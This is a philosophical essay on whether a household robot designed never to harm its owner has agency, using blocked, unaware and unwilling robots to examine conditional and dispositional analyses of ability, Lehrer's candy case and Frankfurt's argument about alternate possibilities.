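# Whether a machine built never to harm its owner has agency: ability and desire in accounts of free will

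## A robot that could hurt its owner and never will

Agency, in philosophy, is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely moving or being moved. A person who lifts a cup acts, but the cup does not, and neither does a person whose arm jerks in a spasm. Philosophers usually explain the difference by appealing to what someone is able to do and what she wants to do, and many accounts of free will also use ability and desire. In humans the two overlap so much that it is hard to see what each contributes. A machine seems able to have one without the other, because engineers can supply its strength and its goals separately.

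A household robot is strong enough to break its owner's arm, but its makers designed it so that it never will. Whether the robot is an agent, whether it is able to harm its owner, and whether it refrains freely all depend on how they did this.

Suppose the owner asks for tea, then stands in the kitchen doorway with one arm stretched across the quickest route to the kettle. Three kinds of robot would each bring the tea late and leave the owner unhurt, but for different reasons. The blocked robot selects the route through the arm and starts forward, but a separate device cuts the power to its motors before it touches anyone. The unaware robot never considers a route through the owner, because its planning software treats people as it treats walls. The unwilling robot does consider pushing through, and predicts that this would break the arm. It ranks that option below every other, including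 never fetching the tea, because one of its goals is that the owner stay unhurt.

An onlooker might not be able to tell the three robots apart, but they differ in what would happen if something changed. Without its device, the blocked robot would break the arm the next afternoon. If the unaware robot's list were longer, the description so far wouldn't be enough to predict what it would do, because it has no ranking for an option it has never encountered. The unwilling robot needs no device and its list is already complete, so someone who wanted it to break the arm would have to alter its goals or deceive it about the effects of a shove. "Designed not to harm" can describe any of these machines, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others. The philosophical literature on desire bears most directly on the unwilling robot, because it is the only one whose restraint comes from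 what it wants.

### Acting, acting freely and being responsible

In the loosest sense, anything that brings about a change is an agent, including sunlight, but philosophers nearly always mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives examples that form a rough scale. Fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest act in a sense that fire does not. A long tradition distinguishes both from what people do when they go to the store or protest an injustice, which it considers a practical use of reason. Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* adds that agency is a capacity that its holder keeps even when not using it, so an unconscious person is still an agent. Likewise, if a robot can be an agent at all, it is still one while idle on its charging stand.

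Free will is a stronger notion than agency. It is the control over one's choices that many philosophers think a person needs to be morally responsible for them, and accounts differ on what it takes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the two conditions philosophers cite most often are that the agent could have done otherwise and that she is the source of what she does. In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) says that a person has free will if she is at least sometimes able to take more than one of the options she is deciding among. Most people would say that a dog chasing a ball acts, but it takes a further argument to show that the dog has this kind of control.

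Moral responsibility is stronger still. On the understanding most common in the free will debate, a person is responsible for an action if she deserves blame for it when it is wrong, or praise when it goes beyond what others could reasonably expect of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) entry on free will points out that responsibility has conditions of knowledge as well as freedom. Someone who freely pushes past the owner and breaks one of his bones may not be to blame for the break if she had no way of knowing that his bones were brittle. A few philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, doubt that responsibility requires free will at all. Even if the robot were fully responsible, it would earn little praise for not harming its owner, because others could reasonably expect that much of it.

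Much of the dispute about free will concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that it cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) distinguishes two reasons to think determinism threatens free will. The first is that if only one future is possible, nobody ever has an alternative. The second is that if the distant past already contained sufficient conditions for everything a person does, she is not the ultimate source of her actions. Both worries apply to the owner as much as to the robot, because determinism is a thesis about the whole universe. Building a robot that never harms its owner does not show that determinism is true, since the robot could reliably avoid harming its owner even if many other things happened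 by chance. The design raises a separate worry, which is that the robot's conduct has a nearer and more visible source in the engineers who built it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities. It compares a tennis player at the service line, ball and racquet in hand, with an equally well-trained player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, which is a matter of skill and bodily equipment, but only the first has the specific ability, because she is in a position to serve here and now.

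All three robots have the same arms and motors, which suggests that each has the general ability to break a person's arm. The blocked robot lacks the specific ability for as long as its device works. It may also lack the general ability, like a player without hands, or only be prevented from using it, like a player without a racquet, depending on whether the device is part of the robot. Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. By that test, a cut-off switch inside the chassis and one on the kitchen wall protect the owner equally well, but the first removes the robot's narrow ability and the second removes only its wide ability.

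If the unaware robot's gripper slipped and broke someone's arm, then in a thin sense the robot was able to break it, just as a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. Alfred Mele distinguishes this from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. The unaware robot has no such control over harm because it cannot aim at what it never considers. The unwilling robot has the strength and the opportunity, and it has thought of the shove, but philosophers disagree about whether it has the specific ability to do harm. On the conditional analysis, someone is able to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried, chose or wanted to. Much of the case for saying that the unwilling robot can do harm rests on that analysis.

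### Where the demand for both comes from

The pairing of ability with desire goes back at least to Aristotle, who derives it from a puzzle about skills in *Metaphysics*, Book Theta, chapter 5. He holds that some powers have only one effect. Heat, for example, has to warm whatever it meets that can be warmed. But a power that involves reason can produce contrary effects. In his example, medicine, the same knowledge lets a doctor understand both health and its absence, and bring about either. If medicine worked as heat does, acting whenever a patient came near, the doctor would have to cure and sicken the same patient at the same time, which is impossible. Something besides the power must therefore decide, and Aristotle proposes "desire or will". The doctor will produce whichever outcome he decisively wants, once the circumstances are right.

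The household robot fits this pattern fairly well. To lift a frail person out of a chair without injury, it needs a good model of how much force a forearm can take, and it could use the same model to break one. Its strength and knowledge allow either action, and the unwilling robot's goals determine which one it takes. Aristotle would have rejected the comparison, since he restricts powers of this kind to living things.

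Aristotle thinks there is no need to add "if nothing external prevents it" when saying that someone has a power, because the absence of external hindrances is already among the conditions of having it. Taken strictly, this means that the blocked robot has no power to break arms while the device is on. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, softens this result by distinguishing the power someone has just by having learned an art from the power to exercise it on particular materials at a particular moment. A housebuilder without bricks has the first power but lacks the second. In modern terms, the blocked robot keeps its general ability to break arms but loses the specific one. On Grgić's reading, though, the power to act here and now already includes the desire to use it in a particular direction, so a doctor set on healing does not at that moment have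 the power to harm. The unwilling robot would then lack that power too.

Grgić also warns against reading the chapter as a general theory of action. On Grgić's reading, it explains crafts, where knowledge is separate from the desire to use it. Virtues do not separate the two. When a friendly person raises an arm in greeting, her friendliness governs both what she wants and how she acts, so she is not applying a neutral social skill because of some separate desire. If Grgić is right, Aristotle supports requiring a desire in addition to an ability only where the two are distinct. A robot whose engineers wrote its motor skills in one module and its goals in another would meet that condition more clearly than its owner does.

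The modern version of the demand is stated in terms of reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe, in 1957, and Donald Davidson, in 1963, disagreed about a great deal, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Anscombe used a special sense of the question "Why?", one that a man working a pump can answer by giving his purpose. Davidson analysed a reason as a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there.

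Davidson also claimed that the pair of desire and belief causes the action. Larry might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, but still have gone only for the haircut. Either pair would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's view, the haircut is his reason because the desire for it, together with the matching belief, actually moved him. "Desire" here means a state that represents a goal and moves its holder towards it, and it can be anything from a passing urge to a sense of duty. Philosophers dispute whether the holder must also feel it. The robot that goes round by the hall has a goal of delivering tea and a map on which the hall leads to the kettle, and these at least resemble the desire and the belief that make up a Davidsonian reason.

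This suggests that action requires desire. In *A Regress Argument for Restrictive Incompatibilism*, Vander Laan (2001) says roughly that an agent performs an action only if, a little earlier, it had some desire to perform it. He supports this with the example of hiccups, which come without any desire and do not seem to be things that a person does. The desire need not be the agent's strongest, and the principle alone does not settle what agents are able to do. If the principle is right, the robot, which has no desire to break the arm, will not break it as an action of its own. Concluding that it cannot break the arm requires a further, contested argument.

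Some philosophers reject even the modest version. McGinn, in *Action Explanation*, holds that an agent can act with neither a belief nor a desire. He argues that a man who walks into the next room forms no belief that putting one foot forward will get him there; his body is "programmed to act that way". Davidson's defenders can reply that beliefs and desires may cause an action without the agent consciously consulting them. That seems right about walking, but it does not show that a desire lies behind every action. If McGinn is right, a movement that comes straight from a machine's program might be an action even without a desire.

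None of this amounts to a definition of agency as ability plus desire, and few philosophers offer one. Ferrero declines to define agency at the start of an inquiry because quick definitions are either uninformative or so broad that they count the sun as an agent when it causes sunburn. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, concedes that his own request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered". One of his examples shows why ability and desire together are not enough. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand opens. He had the ability and the desire, and the desire even caused the matching movement, but he did not let go on purpose or perform any action at all.

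Accounts of freedom contain the nearest thing to the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism treats Thomas Hobbes as a model of the classical view. He thought a man is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will, desire or inclination to do. An earlier entry on free will in the same encyclopedia describes a view it calls minimalist, that someone has free will if she can choose what to do as a way of getting something she wants. Both views support calling the unwilling robot free, at least if its goals count as desires, but count against calling the blocked robot free.

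Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues attempted such an account in 2009. They drop desires altogether and count bacteria as agents because bacteria regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to keep themselves going. But they also require a metabolism, which excludes the robot and other artificial systems that an account based on goals might have included.

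### An agent, or an agent with respect to harm

A looser standard remains, on which an agent is able to do things and wants to do some of them. This can be read in two ways when applied to the robot. If the standard is for agency in general, the robot must have some desires that it acts on, but if it is for agency with respect to harm, the robot must be able to break the arm and want to break it.

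The desire to harm need not be malicious. Anscombe and Davidson both held that the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar performs one action, which is intentional as turning on the light but not as alerting the burglar. Similarly, a robot that broke an arm while shoving its way to the kettle would intend only to get tea. It therefore seems best to treat a desire to make the harmful movement as sufficient. Otherwise even the blocked robot, which starts towards the arm, would lack the relevant desire.

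All three machines may well be agents in general. Each fetches the tea, and if a machine's goals can be desires, each acts on a desire in doing so. But none is an agent with respect to harm. The blocked robot wants to push through but lacks the specific ability. The unwilling robot has the strength and the opportunity but lacks the desire. The unaware robot lacks both the desire and any ability to do harm on purpose.

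However, agency with respect to harm would be a poor test of whether something is an agent. Ferrero lists punching someone hard enough to make his nose bleed among the things that people might be able to do but will never do. A mild person with no wish to punch anyone fails the test for punching, but she is no less an agent than she would be if she had a taste for violence. If her failure shows anything, it may be that not punching people isn't her doing.

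### Whether leaving the arm alone is something the robot does

People refrain from only a few of the things they don't do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, a man at his desk is not swimming the English Channel or flying over the moon, but it would be strange to say he is refraining from either. In another, a man does refrain when he holds back from striking an opponent in a fit of anger. When the robot doesn't harm its owner, it could be like either man.

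The blocked robot does not refrain from anything. Vander Laan imagines a man whose phone explodes before he can answer it, and classes him as prevented. A robot whose motors have lost power is prevented too. The unaware robot is harder to classify. In Vander Laan's view, an agent who turns left thereby refrains from turning right, even if he never thinks of turning right, and he may desire to refrain simply because he desires to turn left. By that reasoning, the unaware robot refrains from breaking the arm whenever it goes round by the hall. This seems too broad, because the robot would also be refraining from every other route that its software cannot represent, and refraining would then hardly differ from not doing. The unwilling robot is better described as refraining, since it considered the shove and rejected it because of what the shove would do.

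Vander Laan assumes that refraining is a kind of action. Others think that it shows agency without being an action. Someone who skips a party in protest may spend the evening asleep, doing nothing that could count as the protest. Maria Alvarez explains this by describing the power to act as a two-way power, to do a thing or to refrain from it, which a person uses in settling on either. Randolph Clarke, who wants to keep the causal account of action, holds that someone who intentionally omits to do a thing usually has an intention not to do it, and that this intention plays the causal role the account requires. Carolina Sartorio replies that the absence of an intention often explains the omission better, as when a man fails to help his friend move because he never formed the intention to help.

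The unwilling robot is an awkward case for Clarke because it forms an intention to go round by the hall, but nothing in its ranking has to count as a further intention not to shove. On Sartorio's account, the absence of an intention to shove is enough, but the unaware robot lacks that intention too, so her account needs some addition to distinguish the two machines. The obvious candidate is the reason the intention is missing, which in the unwilling robot is a goal that concerns the owner.

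If refraining is an action, then by the principle that action requires desire, it requires a desire to refrain. The unwilling robot's goal that its owner stay unhurt is a good candidate for that desire. The robot could then be exercising its agency over harm every time it spares the owner's arm, without ever wanting to break it, so a desire to harm would be the wrong desire to require. The ability requirement is harder to drop. The man at his desk is not refraining from flying over the moon, and the plainest explanation is that he could not fly there if he tried. Likewise, the unwilling robot refrains from breaking its owner's arm only if it was able to break it.

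## The view that the robot can do harm because it would if it wanted to

Classical compatibilists would say that the unwilling robot is able to break its owner's arm, because all it lacks is the wish to. David Hume gave this idea its best-known statement in 1748, when he defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities). Someone with this liberty can stay still or move, whichever she chooses. Hume thought that everyone who is not in chains has it, and that the long dispute over liberty and necessity was only about words.

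### From Hume's definition to a formula

Twentieth-century philosophers turned the definition into the conditional analysis of ability, which in its most common form reads:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

Here S is an agent and A is an action. Under the formula, anyone who would succeed if she tried has the ability, and anyone who has the ability would succeed if she tried. G. E. Moore's 1912 version had "chose" in place of "tried". As Kittle (2023) recounts in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, later writers objected that people do many things without first choosing to, and that stopping to choose can spoil a skilled performance. Trying seemed less open to these objections because it need not be a separate step before the action. Someone trying to open a jar, for example, is already doing whatever she thinks will open it.

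Compatibilists like the formula because it allows for unused abilities in a deterministic world. Suppose the past and the laws of nature had fixed, long before the owner asked for tea, that the unwilling robot would go round by the hall. It could still be true that the robot would have pushed through if it had tried, just as a match that nobody will ever strike would light if someone struck it. If that is all it takes to be able to do otherwise, agents often could have done otherwise even if determinism is true, as Vetter and Jaster (2017) explain in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*.

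The unwilling robot passes the test. It is strong enough, the arm is within reach and no device would intervene, so it would succeed if it tried to break the arm. The blocked robot fails because its device would stop the attempt. The blocked robot is actually trying to reach the kettle, not to break anything, but it also fails a looser version of the test that Roderick Chisholm considered in 1964. On that version, an agent can do a thing if trying something else would bring it about. Trying the short route to the kettle would not break the arm while the device is on.

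In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply the conditional analysis to AI models and propose a thin notion of trying. On their account, a model is trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. One test is to change something relevant to the task and see whether the output changes, then change something irrelevant and see whether it stays the same. This requires no assumption about whether the model feels anything. To test the household robot, an observer could move the owner's arm and leave the kettle where it is. A robot that followed the arm would be trying to hit it, while one that kept heading for the kettle would be trying to fetch tea.

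Harding and Sharadin also discuss a machine much like the blocked robot, a language model whose every harmful output is intercepted by a perfect filter. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but that the model and filter together lack it. They think that what counts as part of the model is largely a matter of convention, and they suggest including whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test. By that rule, if the makers never test the robot with its cut-off device disabled, the device is part of the robot and the robot is unable to break arms. The rule is convenient for comparing test results but less convincing as an account of what the robot can do, because a robot doesn't gain an ability when someone decides to test it differently.

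The unaware robot satisfies the formula too easily. If it tried to break the arm, its motors would be strong enough, so by the formula it is able to. But it could not try unless someone had first rewritten its planning software to include routes through people. Kittle describes a similar case. Kasumi is deciding between a bike ride and a novel, and there is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone at 1:05 to say that she has won a car in a draw she doesn't know she entered. The phone never rings. If she had tried at 1:06 to confirm her details, she would have got the car, but claiming it was never in her power. Breaking the arm is equally outside the unaware robot's power, even though the robot is strong enough to do it.

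Kittle uses the case of Kasumi against Chisholm's 1967 amendment, which requires that nothing in the past was sufficient to prevent the attempt. Kasumi meets this condition because the call had a small chance of coming. A compatibilist could not use the amendment anyway, because if determinism is true, the past was sufficient to prevent every attempt that nobody makes.

### The man who cannot touch the candy

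In 1968 Keith Lehrer published a counterexample that many philosophers thought refuted the formula. He imagines being offered a bowl of small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and does not choose one. If he had chosen one, he would have taken it, since his hand works and the bowl is in front of him. But because of his aversion he is "utterly unable to touch one". Susan Wolf described a similar case in 1990. A person attacked on a dark street would have screamed if she had chosen to, but she is too frightened even to consider it. The formula implies that Lehrer is able to take a candy and that the person attacked is able to scream, though both seem unable to. Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, call this the problem of volitional incapacity.

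The unwilling robot's case has the same structure. If the robot tried to break the arm, it would succeed, but it acts only on the option it ranks first, and it ranks every harmful option last. It therefore cannot try while its goals stay the same. Harding and Sharadin notice the same problem for AI models. They imagine training so effective that a model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever a user typed. The training would then seem to have removed the ability, although it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. They are unsure whether a conditional about such a thin kind of trying is definitely true or false.

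Their doubt is reasonable, because there is more than one way to imagine the unwilling robot trying to do harm. One way is to imagine a different history, in which the makers gave the robot goals that led to the attempt. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading. The attempt then makes sense, but the robot that makes it wants different things from the actual one. Another way is to keep the robot's history and goals the same and imagine that a command to shove simply appears in its motor system. The conditional is then plainly true of the actual robot, but a movement that arose this way, against everything the robot wanted, would hardly be its own attempt. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) offer compatibilist analyses of ability for both readings, so a compatibilist does not have to choose one in advance, although each reading has a problem when applied to the unwilling robot.

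A defender of the formula could accept that the man is psychologically unable to take the candy and say that the formula concerns only non-psychological ability. The unwilling robot would then be able to break the arm in the same sense that the man is able to take the candy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a strategy of this sort to Rogers Albritton, but objects that the ordinary notion of ability seems to include psychological requirements as well as physical ones. That seems right, because telling a friend with a severe phobia of spiders that she could pick one up would miss the point, even if nothing were wrong with her hands.

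### Repairing the formula

Donald Davidson thought the problem came from putting verbs like "choose" and "try" in the if-clause. Choosing and trying are actions, so it always makes sense to ask whether someone can do them. In 1973 he proposed a version with only mental states in the if-clause. Roughly, an agent can do something intentionally if she does it whenever she has desires and beliefs that rationalise it, or give her a reason to do it. Having a desire is not an action, so the question of whether she can perform it should not arise.

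But can the agent have the desire? Lehrer's man would eat a red candy if he wanted one and believed that reaching into the bowl would get him one, but his aversion keeps him from wanting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the objection applies whichever mental state the formula mentions. Similarly, the unwilling robot would break its owner's arm if it had an overriding goal that a broken arm would serve, but its design keeps it from having any such goal.

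Taken literally, Davidson's version also implies that this robot cannot push through intentionally. The robot wants to deliver the tea and knows that the route past the arm is the shortest, so it already has a desire and a belief that would rationalise pushing through, yet it goes round by the hall. By the same reasoning, a dieter who wants the cake in front of her but leaves it would be unable to eat it. To avoid this odd result, Davidson's formula has to refer to desires that outweigh any opposing ones, and the robot's makers ruled out a desire like that.

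In 1999, Christopher Peacocke kept the original conditional but added the requirement that the agent's trying be a close possibility. A possibility is distant if people can reasonably rely on it not happening, and close otherwise. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of toxic fumes getting into a railway carriage, which is a distant possibility if the carriage is safely insulated but a close one if the fumes stay out only because luggage happens to be blocking them.

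Anyone who knows about the aversion can rely on Lehrer's man not to reach for a red candy, so on Peacocke's account he is unable to take one. The unwilling robot is likewise unable to break the arm, because its makers designed it so that its owner could rely on it not to. On this account, none of the three robots has the ability. The blocked robot fails the original conditional, and for the other two an attempt is only a distant possibility. But a badly made robot whose goals might drift would have the ability. If an agent can refrain only from what it is able to do, then only an unreliable robot could refrain from breaking its owner's arm. This may be a reason to doubt that refraining requires Peacocke's kind of ability.

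The encyclopedia entry raises a different objection. Suppose a man's aversion to red candy is a passing mood that could lift at any moment. While it lasts, he is as unable to take a red candy as Lehrer's man. But nobody can rely on his not trying, so his trying is a close possibility, and Peacocke's account implies that he is able to take one. The same objection applies to a robot with a bug that occasionally deletes its owner's safety from its goals for a minute. Between these lapses, it is as unable to begin a shove as a robot without the bug, but Peacocke's account implies that only the faulty robot is able to break the arm.

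A defender of Peacocke might reply that we should count only possibilities in which the mood or the goal stays the same. That gives the right result in both cases, but the defender must then say which other facts about the agent to hold fixed. If all of them are held fixed, along with the laws of nature, determinism rules out every attempt the agent doesn't make, and the account no longer supports compatibilism.

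Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan proposed another repair in 2017. On their account, an agent can do something if some action is practically available to her and trying that action would result in her doing the thing. Roughly, an action is practically available if she could reasonably conclude in favour of it, given the goal in question. They suggest that taking the candy is not practically available to a man too phobic even to consider it. Kittle replies that the man might not know about his phobia, so he could consider the matter, decide to take the candy and then find himself unable to reach for it.

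The unwilling robot is in some ways like Kittle's man. It can work out that a shove is an effective way to break an arm, so the shove seems to be available if availability depends on what an agent could conclude given a goal. Harding and Sharadin apply the same idea to language models but measure availability by how probable it is that the model will perform the action. For the unwilling robot, that probability is zero or as close to zero as its makers could get it. So the robot may be able to break the arm under the first definition of availability but not the second.

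Kittle thinks the problem is more basic than these details. If trying is simply acting, then asking whether Lehrer's man can try to take the candy just repeats the original question of whether he can act. A condition that correctly identified who is able to try would already be an account of ability, so the conditional would add nothing. Moore's version, which uses "chose", is less vulnerable because its defender can treat choosing as a special kind of act and explain the ability to choose separately. That explanation is essential for the unwilling robot, however, since nobody doubts that it could carry out a harmful choice if it made one.

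### Abilities as dispositions

Since 2003 Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have revived the compatibilist answer by comparing abilities with dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile even though it would not break if someone struck it, so fragile things cannot be defined as those that would break if struck. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Vetter and Jaster give the related example of a live wire with a safety device that would turn it off the moment anyone touched it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but would not do so. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it would vanish just when something was about to trigger it.

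These examples show that simple conditionals fail even for glasses and wires, which involve neither minds nor freedom. The new dispositionalists infer that the conditional analysis was right to connect ability with trying but needed something other than a simple conditional. In Fara's version, someone has the ability to do a thing in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. This deals well with failures caused by something outside the agent. A gymnast on a rocking boat would not manage a handstand if she tried, so the conditional analysis implies that she has lost the ability. A dispositionalist can say that she still has it and that the boat is masking it.

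The blocked robot's device works much like the one on the wire, cutting the power just as the robot starts towards the arm. A dispositionalist can therefore say that the robot keeps a general ability to break arms. According to a review of Vihvelin's 2013 book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an agent can keep a narrow ability but lose the wide one because of an obstacle. Something is an obstacle only if the agent would have failed had she tried to act with it present. A cut-off switch on the kitchen wall meets this condition. The unwilling robot's concern for its owner does not seem to, because it keeps the robot from trying rather than making an attempt fail. On this view, the unwilling robot apparently has both the narrow and the wide ability to break the arm.

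Critics doubt that having an ability in this sense is enough for free will. Randolph Clarke argues that if something would prevent an agent from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to her, then it is not up to her whether she uses her capacity. Ann Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, distinguishes local from global abilities and argues that the distinction undermines the dispositional defence of compatibilism. As Vetter and Jaster summarise the criticism, a dispositional account is plausible at best for general abilities, while freedom may require the ability to do otherwise in the agent's actual situation. A dispositionalist can accept this and concede that the blocked robot is not free. The unwilling robot is a harder case, because it has no obstacle in its way and still cannot begin to do harm.

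Dispositionalists disagree about agents who cannot try to act. Fara holds that a thing has no disposition to respond to a condition it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall so that nobody can drop it, he says, is no longer disposed to bounce when dropped. Lehrer's man cannot try to take the candy, so he has no disposition to take it when he tries, and he lacks the ability. On this view, if the unwilling robot's goals make it impossible, in the relevant sense, for it to try to do harm, it lacks the ability to do harm. Clarke objects that bounciness seems to depend on what a ball is like, not on whether it is nailed to something. Salt in a container that no one can open is still soluble. If Clarke is right, the dispositionalist needs a different explanation of what is wrong with Lehrer's man.

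### Being able to do it and being able to bring oneself to do it

Vihvelin denies that such people lack the ability. She argues that Wolf's victim is able to scream because she knows how to and there is nothing wrong with her voice. The victim lacks a different ability, the ability to bring herself to scream, because her fear keeps her from choosing or trying to do what she thinks she has good reason to do. People who call her unable to scream are confusing these two abilities. By the same reasoning, Lehrer's man can take the candy but cannot bring himself to, and the unwilling robot can break the arm but cannot bring itself to.

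Vihvelin allows that in some contexts it is also correct to say simply that such a person can't do it. She thinks an ability can be a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions in response to desires and beliefs and to reason about what to do. Vetter and Jaster explain why the denial can be correct by applying this view to Betty, a woman in a coma. If the coma has damaged the mechanism that turns attempts into movements, Betty has lost the ability to raise her arm. If it only prevents her from trying, she has kept one relevant disposition and lost others. Speakers who deny that she can raise her arm have more of the bundle in mind.

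Vetter and Jaster reply that the coma might leave the whole bundle of dispositions intact. Suppose it prevents Betty from having any mental states but preserves every mechanism that would take her from one state to the next. She would then have all the dispositions needed to add 279 and 315 in her head, yet there would still be a good sense in which she couldn't do it. They conclude that an ability requires the power to start the action as well as the machinery to complete it. The unwilling robot is a less extreme case because it does reason and form intentions. But like Betty, it has machinery it can't set in motion, since it could turn a decision to harm its owner into a shove but can never make that decision.

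Southwood and Gilabert argue that Vihvelin's distinction cannot save the conditional analysis, whatever bringing oneself to do something involves. Suppose first that it means acting on a choice reached by deliberation. Terror might leave Wolf's victim unable to deliberate but still capable of trying to scream on impulse. In that case she is able to scream, as Vihvelin says. But if the conditional analysis refers to the same kind of choice, then an agent is able to do only what she would do if she chose it after deliberation. That is false. Someone who walks through a friend's door as the friend throws a cricket ball may be able to catch it, even though it would hit the vase behind her if she stopped to deliberate.

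Alternatively, bringing oneself to act may require only the kind of choice that every intentional action involves. The cricket ball example is then no problem, because the catch also involves such a choice. But someone who cannot make even that choice has no way to perform the action, and it is hard to see how she could still be able to perform it. Vihvelin's defender might insist that she can perform it but can't bring herself to. Southwood and Gilabert answer that the obvious reason for saying she can't bring herself to do it is that she has no way of doing so, which also shows that she can't do it.

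A defender could analyze ability in terms of trying, and bringing oneself to act in terms of deliberate choice. This works for a victim who could still scream on impulse, but it does not help with someone who cannot try at all, and Lehrer's man may be such a person.

Vihvelin's distinction seems to apply less naturally to the unwilling robot than to people. People can move from habit or reflex as well as by decision, so a person who could never decide to hit anyone might still lash out. Everything the robot does, as described, comes from its ranking of options. If its makers added a fast reflex that could swing the arm without using the ranking, the distinction would apply more naturally. But such a movement would not show that the robot could intentionally choose harm.

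Whether the robot can do harm depends largely on what it means to be incapable of choosing. Southwood and Gilabert leave this open, but suggest that it might mean being robustly disposed not to choose. The unwilling robot fits that description, but so does a gentle person who would never hit anyone, and many people would hesitate to say that she is unable to hit someone. If a robust disposition is not enough for incapacity, Vihvelin may be right about the robot even if she is wrong about the man with the candy.

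### What follows if the conditional is true

A compatibilist wants to conclude that the unwilling robot could have done otherwise in the sense freedom requires. Peter van Inwagen objects that compatibilists often present an analysis of ability, defend it against counterexamples and assume they have defended compatibilism. But the analysis is a premise that needs its own support, because any argument that determinism rules out unused abilities is also an argument against an analysis that permits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this defeats only an ambitious compatibilist, who hopes to convert opponents. A more modest compatibilist, who never accepted the incompatibilist arguments, can still use an analysis to explain how abilities could exist in a deterministic world.

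The unwilling robot has the strength, knowledge and opportunity to break the arm, but Lehrer's man also has everything he needs to take the candy. Even a modest compatibilist who thinks the robot is able and the man is not must therefore find a relevant difference between them. The difference is probably that the man's aversion can keep him from doing something he sees good reason to do, as fear does to Wolf's victim. The robot's goals never do this, because it has no reason to break the arm that outweighs its reason not to. Some philosophers think this is also why a person such as Luther, who said he could do no other, may still act freely.

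## The view that an agent unable to bring itself to do harm is still free

When the authorities told Martin Luther to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, he reaffirmed it and allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett used the story in 1984 to argue that free will does not require alternatives. As List (2025) recounts in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Dennett's point is that we regard Luther's stand as a free choice because he was its author, even though he apparently could not have acted otherwise. According to *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity*, people see this kind of inability as adding weight to a decision, not as a deficit.

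If Dennett is right, a compatibilist doesn't need the conditional analysis. She can grant that the unwilling robot is unable to break its owner's arm and still call its restraint free, as long as the restraint comes from the robot in the right way. Of the three robots, only the unwilling one seems to restrain itself, because a device stops the blocked robot and the unaware robot never decides whether to break the arm.

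List thinks instead that Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. On this reading, Luther had a real choice and strongly endorsed one option, so the story gives no reason to drop the requirement that free agents have alternatives. On both readings, Luther knew how to recant, but his convictions ruled it out. The readings differ on whether to hold those convictions fixed when asking what he could do.

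List's reading seems to fit Luther better than the robot. People do abandon their values, sometimes because of an argument and sometimes out of fear, so it makes sense to say that Luther could have abandoned his. The unwilling robot, as described, has no way to give up its concern for its owner, and only its makers can remove that concern. List's broader account of possibility may still give the robot alternatives, but the comparison with Luther does not.

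### An intervener who never has to act

In a more influential argument, the inability comes from outside the agent, so the argument does not depend on how anyone reads Luther. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. He thought the principle owed much of its appeal to cases such as hypnosis and coercion, where the same thing both makes a person act and leaves him no alternative. He looked for cases in which something removes the alternatives without making the person act.

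He starts with a case in which Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, he seems just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have been enough to make him act.

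An objector could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. To avoid this, Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will make him decide to do it and then do it, perhaps by hypnosis, by manipulating his brain, or by whatever other method the reader thinks would remove the ability to do otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he acted exactly as he would have if Black had never existed, and Frankfurt concludes that he is just as responsible as he would have been in that case.

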